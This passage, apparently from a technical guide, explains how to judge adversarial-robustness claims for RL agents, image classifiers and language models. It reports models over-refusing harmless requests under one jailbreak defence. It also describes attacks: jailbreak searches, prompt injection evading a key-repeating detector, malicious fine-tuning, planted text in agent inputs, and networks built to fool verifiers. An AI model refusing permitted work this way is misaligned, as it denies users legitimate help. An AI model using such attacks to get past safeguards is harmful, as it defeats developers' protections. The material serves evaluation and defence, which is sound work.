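Andam and colleagues used three attacks that need training before use: Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. The last two train a second agent by reinforcement learning to choose false observations that make the first agent perform worse. Because such attacks depend heavily on their settings, the team trained 2,328 attackers for each defence on each task. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. The whole evaluation took about 33,000 hours of processor time.

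| Task | Original penalty, no attack | Original penalty, worst attack | Best method, no attack | Best method, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,617 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 | 401 | 5,585 | 4,644 |

The Hopper figure of 1,129 is close to the 1,224 that Huan Zhang and colleagues reported six years earlier, so their test on that task was a good one. On Walker2d the penalty did far worse, scoring 401 compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier study. Stronger attacks explain only part of this drop, because Robust Sarsa alone, one of the original attacks, cut the new agent's score to 803. The two studies trained different agents, and the result evidently depends a good deal on the training run.

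The methods that Andam and colleagues propose, which adjust the weight of the penalty during training, are the best in the table. Older combinations also did well. Adding the original penalty to two rival methods, Radial and WocaR-RL, raised the worst-attack reward in all six cases. On Walker2d it rose from 543 to 3,977 for Radial and from 185 to 4,444 for WocaR-RL. The penalty is therefore useful, even though it gave almost no protection by itself on Walker2d.

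These figures probably overstate the methods' typical performance somewhat. For each method, Andam and colleagues trained many agents, kept those that performed well, screened them with 40 attackers and reported the one that did best under the full attack. A developer who trains a single agent may get a much worse one. Results also depend on the settings. One of the new methods lets the developer set how much loss of reward under attack is tolerable. On HalfCheetah, tightening this limit from 20% to 10% was meant to increase robustness but instead cut the reward under Robust Sarsa from 4,680 to 888.

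No attack was reliably the strongest. Robust Sarsa, the oldest, did the most damage in 13 of the 24 combinations of method and task, SA-RL in eight and PA-AD in three. Many of the differences were small, but on HalfCheetah one agent scored 4,681 under Robust Sarsa and 3,728 under SA-RL. The three tasks did not include Humanoid, which had the most impressive original result.

### A minimax-trained detector

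Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector that Nasr and colleagues attacked along with eleven other defences, also relies on a stand-in. A detector model receives a secret key, an instruction to repeat it, and the suspect text. The text passes if the detector repeats the key; otherwise, the text has presumably diverted it. The designers chose a minimax objective to make the detector sensitive to adaptive injections, and reported that it missed almost none, even when they attacked it with GCG.

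Nasr and colleagues evaded the detector in every case they tried. Their reinforcement-learning attack had to evade the detector and also make the main model do a different task, such as classifying spam when the user had asked for the sentiment of a text. The main model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

The minimax objective made the detector better at noticing text that stops it from repeating a key, but a text can redirect the main model while the detector still repeats the key. The training search may also have been too narrow, and a broader one might have taught the detector to catch these texts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be true.

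### Worst-case training of language models

Newer methods apply worst-case training to the language model itself. The main evidence for three recent ones comes from their own designers, so their published evidence lacks the independent testing that makes the image results convincing.

WARDEN is the closest of the three to a maximin regulariser, but its worst case is, unusually, over the mix of training examples. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) builds WARDEN on existing methods that attack a model during training by changing its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it. Those methods average the loss over all the attacked examples. WARDEN gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss, as if an opponent could choose any mix within a set KL divergence of the original. The opponent's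 best choice gives an example with loss $L$ a weight proportional to $e^{L/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ means a harsher opponent. With two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, and $\tau = 1$, the weights are 12% and 88%, and the weighted average loss rises from 2 to 2.76. With $\tau = 10$, the weights are 45% and 55%, which is close to equal weighting.

The opponent can only reweight attacks that the older method has already generated. Yiwei Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that reweighting hard examples doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

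They tested with plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, and two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. The largest improvement was on Mistral-7B, where the average success rate across the four attacks fell from 44% to 21%. But this average makes the defence look stronger than it is against the best single attack. For this model, that was the plain harmful request, which still succeeded 32.5% of the time.

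Each test also used only 40 prompts, so a score of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Some of the safety came from refusing harmless requests. One version of Llama-3-8B resisted every attack but complied with only 65% of harmless requests, and a version of Zephyr-7B complied with only 47.5%. The designers ran these attacks themselves, and the attacks are standard ones that don't exploit anything specific to WARDEN.

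In AdvGame, described in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), an attacking language model rewrites requests and a defending model answers them, and both keep learning as they play. The attacker earns a reward when the defender gives a real answer to a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues chose this over a maximin objective, in which the attacker's reward would be the exact opposite of the defender's, because the attacker could then win by confusing the defender into writing nonsense, which is neither harmful nor useful.

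| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

The figures are attack success rates. PAIR, like TAP, uses a language model to write readable attacks. Self-RedTeam, an earlier method, does use directly opposed rewards, but it also makes one model play both sides, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. AdvGame did much better against readable attacks but no better against GCG, which produces strings of odd-looking tokens. Paulus and colleagues expected this. They kept the attacker's writing close to normal text to make the search manageable, and they leave unreadable attacks to a separate filter. A claim based on AdvGame should therefore exclude unreadable attacks or include the filter in the tested system.

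The AdvGame paper describes these tests as adaptive, and the attacks did run against the defended model. But they are general-purpose attacks that nobody had redesigned for AdvGame, and they are much weaker than the search that broke the twelve defences. On the defended Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded 12.8% of the time, while a fixed set of published jailbreaks succeeded 42% of the time, hardly less than their 49.3% against the original model. The two tests used different requests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 12.8% is clearly not the worst case for this model.

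The third method deals with an attacker who has the model's weights and can retrain it. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) calls its method PATCHER. The developers first imitate the attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful examples for many steps. They record the total change in the parameters, $\delta$, and then train the original parameters $\theta$ to give safe answers with and without that change:

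$$\alpha\, L(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the loss on safe answers and $\alpha$ sets the balance. They reuse each $\delta$ for several updates, because computing a new one every time would cost too much. That saving moves the method away from a true best reply, much as the fixed opponents did in Go.

The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after an attacker retrained the model on one of three harmful datasets. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and the second is for PATCHER.

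| Attacker's dataset | AdvBench requests | BeaverTails requests | HEx-PHI requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56% → 18% | 39% → 18% | 59% → 27% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% → 37% | 30% → 19% | 67% → 48% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76% → 71% | 25% → 16% | 71% → 57% |

The reductions reported in the paper's summary (67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% compared with the next-best method) match the first row. With the Toxic-DPO data, the reduction on AdvBench requests was only about 6%. An attacker would pick the dataset that works best, so the last row is the relevant one for the AdvBench and HEx-PHI requests.

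An earlier defence, TAR, also simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. In the same tests, attacks on TAR succeeded between 72% and 97% of the time, a worse result than ordinary fine-tuning in every column. The testers were independent of TAR's developers, but they were promoting a competing method and may not have found TAR's best settings. The figures therefore don't settle whether TAR works, but it would be unwise to rely on it without an explanation for them.

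### A checklist for judging a maximin defence

1. Write down what the opponent could choose during training. Changes to an image, the weights given to old examples and changes to a model's parameters all lead to different claims. A worst case over one of them is not evidence about the others.

2. Find out how the developers searched for the worst case: how many steps, how many starting points, and how often they recomputed the attack. Then run a much longer search on the finished model. For the image models that have held up, stronger attacks took off about three points or less. A drop of twenty points means the training search was too weak.

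3. Attack again with a different kind of search inside the same limits, such as a trained attack network or a method that uses only the model's answers.

4. Aim at the harm itself. If the penalty limits changes in an agent's actions, attack its reward. If a detector checks for a secret key, attack the model that the detector protects.

5. Measure robustness on new inputs, and compare the defence with a minimax-trained model of the same size, stopped at its best point.

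6. Try at least one attack from just outside the perturbation set and report it separately. It doesn't refute the claim, but users need to know how quickly the protection runs out.

7. Check what the defence costs in ordinary accuracy, reward or harmless requests refused. A model that refuses everything is very hard to jailbreak.

8. Ask for results from several training runs, with the median as well as the best. If the developers chose the reported model by its score under attack, test it with attacks that played no part in the choice.

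9. Find out who ran the attacks, and whether outsiders have had the weights, the code and enough time to try their own.

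## Reading a certificate of robustness

A certificate proves that no perturbation in the allowed set changes the model's output on one specific input. It therefore covers every attack restricted to that set, including those nobody has invented yet.

A regulariser trained by approximate search gives no such proof, however well it works. Huan Zhang and colleagues trained two Pong agents with their penalty, one using search and the other using convex relaxation. Both kept the maximum score of 21 under attack. The relaxation certified every action of the agent trained with it, but none of the actions of the agent trained with search.

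This doesn't mean the first agent is fragile. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact certification methods, which always determine whether an allowed attack exists, from conservative ones, which either prove that none exists or reach no conclusion. A conservative method may reach no conclusion even when the model is robust.

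### Pushing the perturbation set through a network

A network with two neurons is enough to show how the proofs work. It computes

$$h_1 = \max(x_1 + x_2, 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - h_2,$$

and answers "yes" if the score is positive. For the input (6, 4) the score is 10 − 2 = 8. Suppose the attacker can shift each input value by up to 2.5.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) works out the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take, one layer at a time:

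| Quantity | Without attack | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 6 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| $x_2$ | 4 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 | −3 | 7 |
| $h_1$ | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| $h_2$ | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Score | 8 | −2 | 15 |

IBP's lower bound on the score combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, which gives 5 − 7 = −2. This is negative, so IBP can't certify the input. But no attacker can reach −2, because $h_1 = 5$ requires $x_1 = 3.5$ and $h_2 = 7$ requires $x_1 = 8.5$. IBP's bound is unreachable here because it bounds each neuron separately, without requiring both to have the same input.

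Convex relaxation keeps track of them. The first neuron's sum is always positive here, so $h_1$ is exactly $x_1 + x_2$. The second neuron's sum can have either sign, so its graph has a kink. Over the range from −3 to 7, that graph never rises above the straight line between its endpoints, which means $h_2 \le 0.7(x_1 - x_2 + 3)$. Therefore

$$\text{score} \ge x_1 + x_2 - 0.7(x_1 - x_2 + 3) = 0.3x_1 + 1.7x_2 - 2.1.$$

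The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are lowest, at (3.5, 1.5), where it equals 1.5. The score is therefore positive for every allowed input, which proves the answer stays "yes".

An exact method would split the problem at the kink. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the score is $2x_2$, which is at least 3. If $x_1 < x_2$, the score is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 7 because both values are at least 3.5. The true worst score is therefore 3. In a large network, every neuron with a kink in its range can double the number of cases, so the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with the number of such neurons.

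On this input, IBP certifies robustness to shifts below 2 and the relaxation to shifts below 3, while the network is robust to any shift below 4. A certified limit therefore depends on the method as well as the network.

With more than two classes, the certifier computes a lower bound on the correct class's margin over each of the others, and every bound must be positive for the image to be certified. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) applies this rule with CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with a linear relaxation. The paper tests a series of pixel limits up to 16/255 and records the largest one at which each image has a certificate.

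Loose bounds get looser with every layer, so developers usually have to train a network specially to make it certifiable. Training with tighter relaxations tends to give worse results than with plain intervals. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that blames this on the tighter bounds making the training objective discontinuous and hard to optimise. The best recent methods mix an interval bound with ordinary attacks during training. The mixture is no longer a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. Readers of a certificate should therefore ask which verifier produced it, and needn't worry much about how the developers trained the model.

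### Limiting how fast the output can change

Another kind of proof uses a Lipschitz constant, a number $K$ such that the score never changes by more than $K$ times the Euclidean length of the change to the input. If the score is $s$, no change shorter than $|s|/K$ can flip the answer.

In the two-neuron network, each of the two layers of weights stretches a change by at most $\sqrt{2}$, and the step that replaces negative values with zero never stretches it. This gives $K = \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} = 2$, so the certificate covers every change shorter than 8/2 = 4. The bound is exact here, because lowering $x_2$ from 4 to 0 brings the score to zero.

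In most networks, multiplying the layers' constants together gives a $K$ so large that the certificate is useless. Multiplying works well in the example because the first layer stretches every direction equally. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every change, so the whole network has $K = 1$. They trained models of up to two billion parameters this way. Computing a certificate then takes little more than one run of the network and involves no randomness.

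### Randomised smoothing

All the methods so far depend on the network's structure. Randomised smoothing, as Cohen and colleagues describe it, works with any classifier $f$, because it only needs to see the answers. It builds a new classifier $g$ that returns whichever class $f$ gives most often when random noise is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \text{the most likely value of } f(x + \text{noise}),$$

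where the noise on each input value is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. To certify an input:

1. Run $f$ on about 100 noisy copies and note the commonest class.
2. Run it on many fresh noisy copies, usually 10,000 to 100,000, and count how often that class comes up.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound $p$ on the true probability of that class.
4. If $p$ is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, certify every change with a Euclidean length below

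$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. To support a lower bound of 0.9, the class needs about 9,100 votes out of 10,000.

The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced the 90%. When the attacker shifts the input by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves too. The class loses votes fastest if the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift, and its probability then falls to

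$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\big).$$

After a shift of length 0.3, the class's probability is still at least 75%, but a shift of 0.64 could lower it to 50%, where the class may lose its majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that the original probability alone isn't enough to certify a larger radius.

The lower bound comes from a random sample, so it can be wrong. The usual confidence level is 99.9%, which means at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure certifies a radius within which $g$ isn't robust. Certifying 10,000 images would therefore produce at most ten false certificates on average. Hu and colleagues argue that even this error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that raising the confidence would take far more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated. With 9,100 votes out of 10,000, cutting the risk from one in a thousand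 to one in a million reduces the radius only from 0.64 to 0.63. Their complaint about computation is stronger, because each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the largest radius this procedure can certify with $\sigma = 0.5$ is 1.60, and using 100,000 copies raises it only to 1.91.

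The certificate applies to $g$, which nobody can compute exactly. A working system estimates $g$ from a smaller sample and abstains if the vote is too close. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the system abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures when it used 100 samples and on 1% when it used 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force abstention without leaving the certified radius, by shifting the input until the vote is nearly tied. The certificate rules out a different answer but not an abstention, which is a problem if the attacker only wants to stop the system from working.

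The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so developers can put a denoiser in front of the classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does this with diffusion models, which heuristic purifiers also use. With smoothing, though, a poor denoiser lowers the vote and shrinks the radius, but the certificate remains valid.

### Certified actions in reinforcement learning

Huan Zhang and colleagues also certified Atari-playing agents that estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. For each screen, they used convex relaxation to bound how far any other action's estimated value could rise above the chosen action's. If this bound is not positive, no allowed change to the screen can alter the action. The table gives results for agents trained with relaxation when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range.

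| Game | Score without attack | Score under 50-step attack | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,235 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

In RoadRunner, more than half of the actions had no certificate, yet the attack didn't lower the score. Either the agent is more robust than the bound can show, or a better attack exists, and these results don't show which. The agents trained by search had no certified actions in any game, and some were clearly vulnerable. In Freeway, the attack cut the score from 33.9 to 23.7. The Freeway agent with certificates scored only 30 without an attack, but its score stayed at 30 under attack.

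If every action in a game has a certificate, the total score has one too, because the attacker changes only what the agent sees and the game proceeds as before. This holds for Pong, but only for the starting positions tested. If some actions lack certificates, the certifier has to follow every action the agent might take at those steps. With $m$ possible actions at each of $n$ uncertified steps, there are up to $m^n$ sequences to check. At BankHeist's rate, a game of 1,000 steps would have 16 uncertified steps, and even two options at each would give 65,536 sequences. Changing an action also leads to new screens, which may have uncertified actions of their own.

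For robots that move continuously, relaxation can limit how much an action changes, but how that change affects the total reward depends on the robot's surroundings. Huan Zhang and colleagues conclude that certifying total reward is impossible for most tasks.

### Certified accuracy and attacked accuracy

For classifiers, the usual summary is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Melis and colleagues report both figures for pairs of networks with the same design. In each pair, they trained the "teacher" on attacks and the "student" to imitate the teacher while keeping its own interval bounds small.

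| Images and pixel limit | Network | No attack | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.4% | 93.8% | about 0% |
| | Student | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| | Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| | Student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
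| | Student | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The student's accuracy under attack is close to its certified accuracy, so a better attack could lower it only slightly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap is less than one percentage point.

The zeros for the teachers are rough estimates. Melis and colleagues tried only the first ten images for each, and the verifier certified none of them within 1,000 seconds. With ten failures out of ten, the true certification rate could still be as high as about 26%. The verifier might also have certified some images with a longer time limit.

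Certified networks are much less accurate on untouched images. At 8/255, the student's accuracy was 20 points lower than the teacher's on these images and five points lower under attack. The highest certified accuracy in their comparison was 40.4%, from a network with a special Lipschitz design. The best minimax-trained models mentioned earlier keep about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, but without certificates. Those models are much larger, so the comparison overstates the accuracy lost to certification, but the gap is still wide.

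Some certified figures look much better than others because they cover smaller changes. Hu and colleagues certified 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255, and 81.7% with extra training data. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image, moves each value by about two-thirds of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. When the limit is tripled to 108/255, the 81.7% falls to 55.8%.

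On ImageNet, they certified 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at a length of 1. Cohen and colleagues had already reached 37% at a length of 1 in 2019 with randomised smoothing, though they tested only 500 images. Avoiding the small risk of a false certificate therefore still means much lower accuracy at this size of change.

### How a certified system can still fail

A certificate, like minimax training, covers only a specified set of perturbations. For example, a certificate for changes to a game screen doesn't cover an attacker who changes the game itself.

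The developers may also have chosen the wrong property to prove. These certificates show that the output stays the same, but keeping it the same is harmful if it was already wrong or ought to change. In the earlier example of alternating striped labels, a classifier that always answers "yes" would get a perfect certificate on every input and still misclassify about half of them.

Errors in the certifier are harder to notice. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a two-neuron network with weights so small that rounding made an existing certifier compute a Lipschitz constant of zero. A constant of zero means that changing the input cannot affect the output, yet this network changes its answer whenever its input changes sign. The paper's own certifier, whose code comes with a proof of correctness, gave a safe bound of about $7.3 \times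 10^{-12}$.

Even a correct certifier can be wrong about a network that runs on different hardware, because computers round after every operation and the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when worked from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and behave differently once deployed. These networks misled every verifier in the study. An ordinary network is unlikely to mislead a verifier by accident, except where a margin is very close to zero. The danger is greater when the model comes from someone the user doesn't trust.

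Many inputs have no certificate. A certified accuracy of 35.8% means that nearly two-thirds of the test images lack a certified correct answer. The figure describes only the test images, so the operator has to run the certifier on a new input to get a certificate for it.

Certifying every input is useful even when the operator sees only an altered input. If the certificate covers every change of up to $\varepsilon$ around the altered input, it also covers the original, which is at most $\varepsilon$ away, so the model must give both the same answer. An operator who rejects every input without a certificate will therefore never accept an answer that an allowed attack has changed. The attacker can still cause rejections by moving an input close to the decision boundary. Preventing this requires the original to be robust to changes of up to $2\varepsilon$, and the certifier to be good enough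 to prove it.

### What exists for language models

Certificates for language models are much more limited, mainly because there is no agreed perturbation set. Each of the following guarantees covers a narrow kind of attack or depends on an extra assumption.

Certified prompt filtering protects against text added to a harmful request. In erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, a filter checks the prompt, then checks it again with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds any 20 or fewer tokens to the end of a request that the filter would flag, one of the versions is the original request, so the system is certain to block the prompt.

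However, the certificate covers only requests that the filter already recognises, so an attacker can reword the request instead. Many of the attacks that broke the twelve defences described earlier were ordinary sentences, which this certificate wouldn't cover. Checking many versions of a prompt also blocks more harmless ones. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, checking 21 versions would block 19% of harmless prompts. Real errors are probably correlated, which would lower that figure. Wider guarantees quickly become impractical. In a 100-token prompt, allowing for one inserted block of up to 20 tokens takes about 1,800 checks, while allowing for 20 tokens scattered anywhere would take more than $10^{20}$.

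*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents SmoothLLM as a randomised defence against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM resembles randomised smoothing. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether the jailbreak worked. If the random changes disable an attack in 80% of copies, a majority of 11 copies will resist it about 98.8% of the time.

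But the 80% depends on the assumption that the attack stops working once enough of its characters have changed. That is plausible for the odd-looking strings that GCG produces, but much less so for ordinary sentences, which people and language models can usually understand despite a few typing errors. Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't need this assumption, so its guarantee is much stronger.

For agents, system design offers a broader guarantee. In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, one language model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model extracts information from untrusted text, such as emails, but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against security rules.

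Suppose a user asks the agent to find a colleague's address in some meeting notes and send the colleague a file. Text planted in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw it. The planted text can still supply a false address. Whether the file then goes to the attacker depends on the rules, which might forbid sending private files to addresses from untrusted sources or require the user's approval.

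CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, a moderate loss of usefulness. The guarantee depends on people writing good rules and on users reading requests before approving them. It doesn't cover planted text that only makes a summary false, since no forbidden action takes place. It also doesn't cover jailbreaks, because CaMeL is designed on the assumption that the user is trusted.

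## Deciding what may be claimed when no attack is known

Suppose developers test an image classifier on 1,000 pictures. Under their best attacks it gets 450 wrong, so its accuracy under attack is 55%. A verifier certifies correct answers on 400 of the rest, so its certified accuracy is 40%. True robust accuracy, the share of these pictures that the model gets right under every allowed attack, is so far known only to be between 40% and 55%. The range narrows when an attack succeeds on another picture or the verifier certifies another. If every attack fails, the upper limit stays at the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

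Neither the attack nor the verifier settled the other 150 pictures, and only further work on those can narrow the range. If a longer attack fools the model on 60 of them and a slower verifier certifies 50, the range shrinks to 45–49%. Retraining the model to make it easier to certify doesn't narrow the range, because it produces a different model with its own range.

The two figures must come from the same model and pictures, and normally from the same perturbation set. The sets may differ if the certificate's set contains the attack's set, because both figures are then valid bounds for either set. The range describes only these 1,000 pictures. For new pictures of the same kind, sampling error widens it by about three points at each end.

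Most defences for language models have no certificate, so the lower limit on their robustness is zero. If every attack on such a defence has failed, the upper limit is 100%, and its robustness could be anywhere between the two. Any claim must then depend on who attacked the defence and how.

### No successes in 300 attempts

If each attack attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

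$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 failed attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is just under 1%. But at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who also tries 300 times succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The same equation gives both figures, so a longer test doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can make as many attempts as the testers did. To show with the same confidence that 300 attempts would produce a success less than 5% of the time, testers would need about 17,500 failures in a row.

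The Decoder reported that prompt injections failed in all 129 test scenarios against browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If those scenarios were independent draws from the situations that matter, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

Attempts are rarely independent, though. If 300 prompts consist of ten ideas, each reworded 30 times, and the rewordings of each idea succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively made ten independent attempts, and the bound rises from 1% to 26%.

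Attack success against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied widely between scenarios. According to VentureBeat, a single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time against an agent using a graphical interface without safeguards, and 200 attempts raised this to 78.6%. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so a clean result in one setting is weak evidence about another, even for the same model.

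### Attackers who search

The bound also assumes that attackers draw their attempts from the same distribution as the testers, which adaptive attackers don't do. For example, an attack might involve 20 yes-or-no choices of wording and work only if all 20 are right. A random attempt succeeds about once in a million times, so 300 random attempts will almost certainly fail, and the testers will correctly conclude that the success rate is below 1%. But an attacker who can see a score that rises with each right choice can change one choice at a time, keep the changes that help, and succeed within 21 queries.

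The tests with swarms of AI agents described earlier had a similar result. The formula would put the attack success rate below 3% based on Gemini 4 Argon's perfect score against the weaker attacker, but the stronger attacker reached a 34% success rate with its full budget.

An outside test of Anthropic's models found the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covered 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Attacks that only disguised a request almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that kept refining their prompts. An average over all the attempts would hide this difference. The later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), counts a success only if at least four of five judge models agree, while the earlier one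 required a majority of three. Changing such a rule can change the success rate even when the model stays the same, so a claim should state the rule used.

Testers can partly fix the problem by counting a whole search as one attempt. If 300 independent searches of 1,000 queries each all fail, the formula gives an upper bound on that search method's success rate at 1,000 queries per search. The bound doesn't cover better methods, because nobody can randomly sample attacks that haven't been invented.

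### When a failed attack is good evidence

A failed attack is informative if the testers would probably have broken the defence had it been breakable. The table gives the chance that a defence is breakable after testers have failed to break it. Each column is for a different assumed share of comparable defences that are breakable.

| Chance that the testers would find an existing attack | Half of comparable defences are breakable | Nine in ten are breakable |
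|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

If weak testers fail to find an attack, that is little evidence that a defence works. Even a failure by testers who find nine attacks in ten leaves the question almost open if most similar defences have been broken, as published breaks suggest they may have been. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but several facts about a test help to estimate them.

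The most direct way to judge how much a failed attack shows is to check whether the same testers have broken comparable defences. Anthropic has reported that testers from US and British government institutes found universal jailbreaks, techniques that unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, in its earlier safeguards. They produced one by building a system that automatically improved a weaker jailbreak. The British institute also tested Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model. Because the institute had succeeded before, its failure is stronger evidence than a failure by newcomers who spent the same number of hours.

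The amount of effort spent looking for attacks also matters, and users can quickly put in more after public release than testers did before it. Anthropic's testers and partners spent thousands of hours on Fable 5. If one in every 1,000 of 100 million users spends an hour looking for a way round the safeguards, that adds another 100,000 hours.

Testers also need at least as much access as the threat model gives the attacker. Nasr and colleagues urge companies to tell human testers about every defence in the system. Otherwise an attack may fail only because the testers haven't yet worked out what they are attacking.

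Designers want their defence to survive, while rivals and independent researchers gain from breaking it. Criminals who find a working attack have good reason to keep it secret, so "no known attack" may mean that nobody has reported one. Researchers also seldom publish failed attacks, so it is hard to credit a good defence for all the attempts it has survived.

Finally, time without a known attack counts as evidence of robustness only while the system stays the same. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update closed models without notice, often to block a newly reported attack. These updates protect users, but a model that has been public for a year and changes every month has been exposed in its current form for at most a month.

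### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers also rely on assumptions they can't prove. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard for ordinary computers. The encryption method RSA depends on that difficulty, and confidence in it has rested largely on decades of failed attempts to find a fast way to factor. Designers publish their methods, as Kerckhoffs recommended, and specialists build careers on breaking them.

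Failed attacks can mislead cryptographers too. SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, was based on a method published in 2011. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it with about an hour of computing on a single processor core.

The comparison with cryptography fails because nobody has defined a harmful answer as exactly as cryptographers define a break. Nasr and colleagues note that cryptographers typically define security against every possible attacker within a stated limit on computation. That definition also specifies what counts as a break.

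Breaking a cipher and breaking a machine-learning defence also take very different amounts of computation. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and trying a trillion of them per second would take around $10^{19}$ years. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender. Machine-learning defences have no known setting that increases the attacker's work in this way. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may depend on the computation needed to break it, but don't count one that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours.

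Evidence from failed attacks also accumulates more easily in cryptography. Many encryption systems depend on the same few mathematical problems, often with a proof that breaking the system would mean solving the problem, so each failed attempt to solve one of these problems is evidence that all the systems depending on it are secure. A heuristic defence usually depends on an assumption of its own, and developers may replace the model it protects within months.

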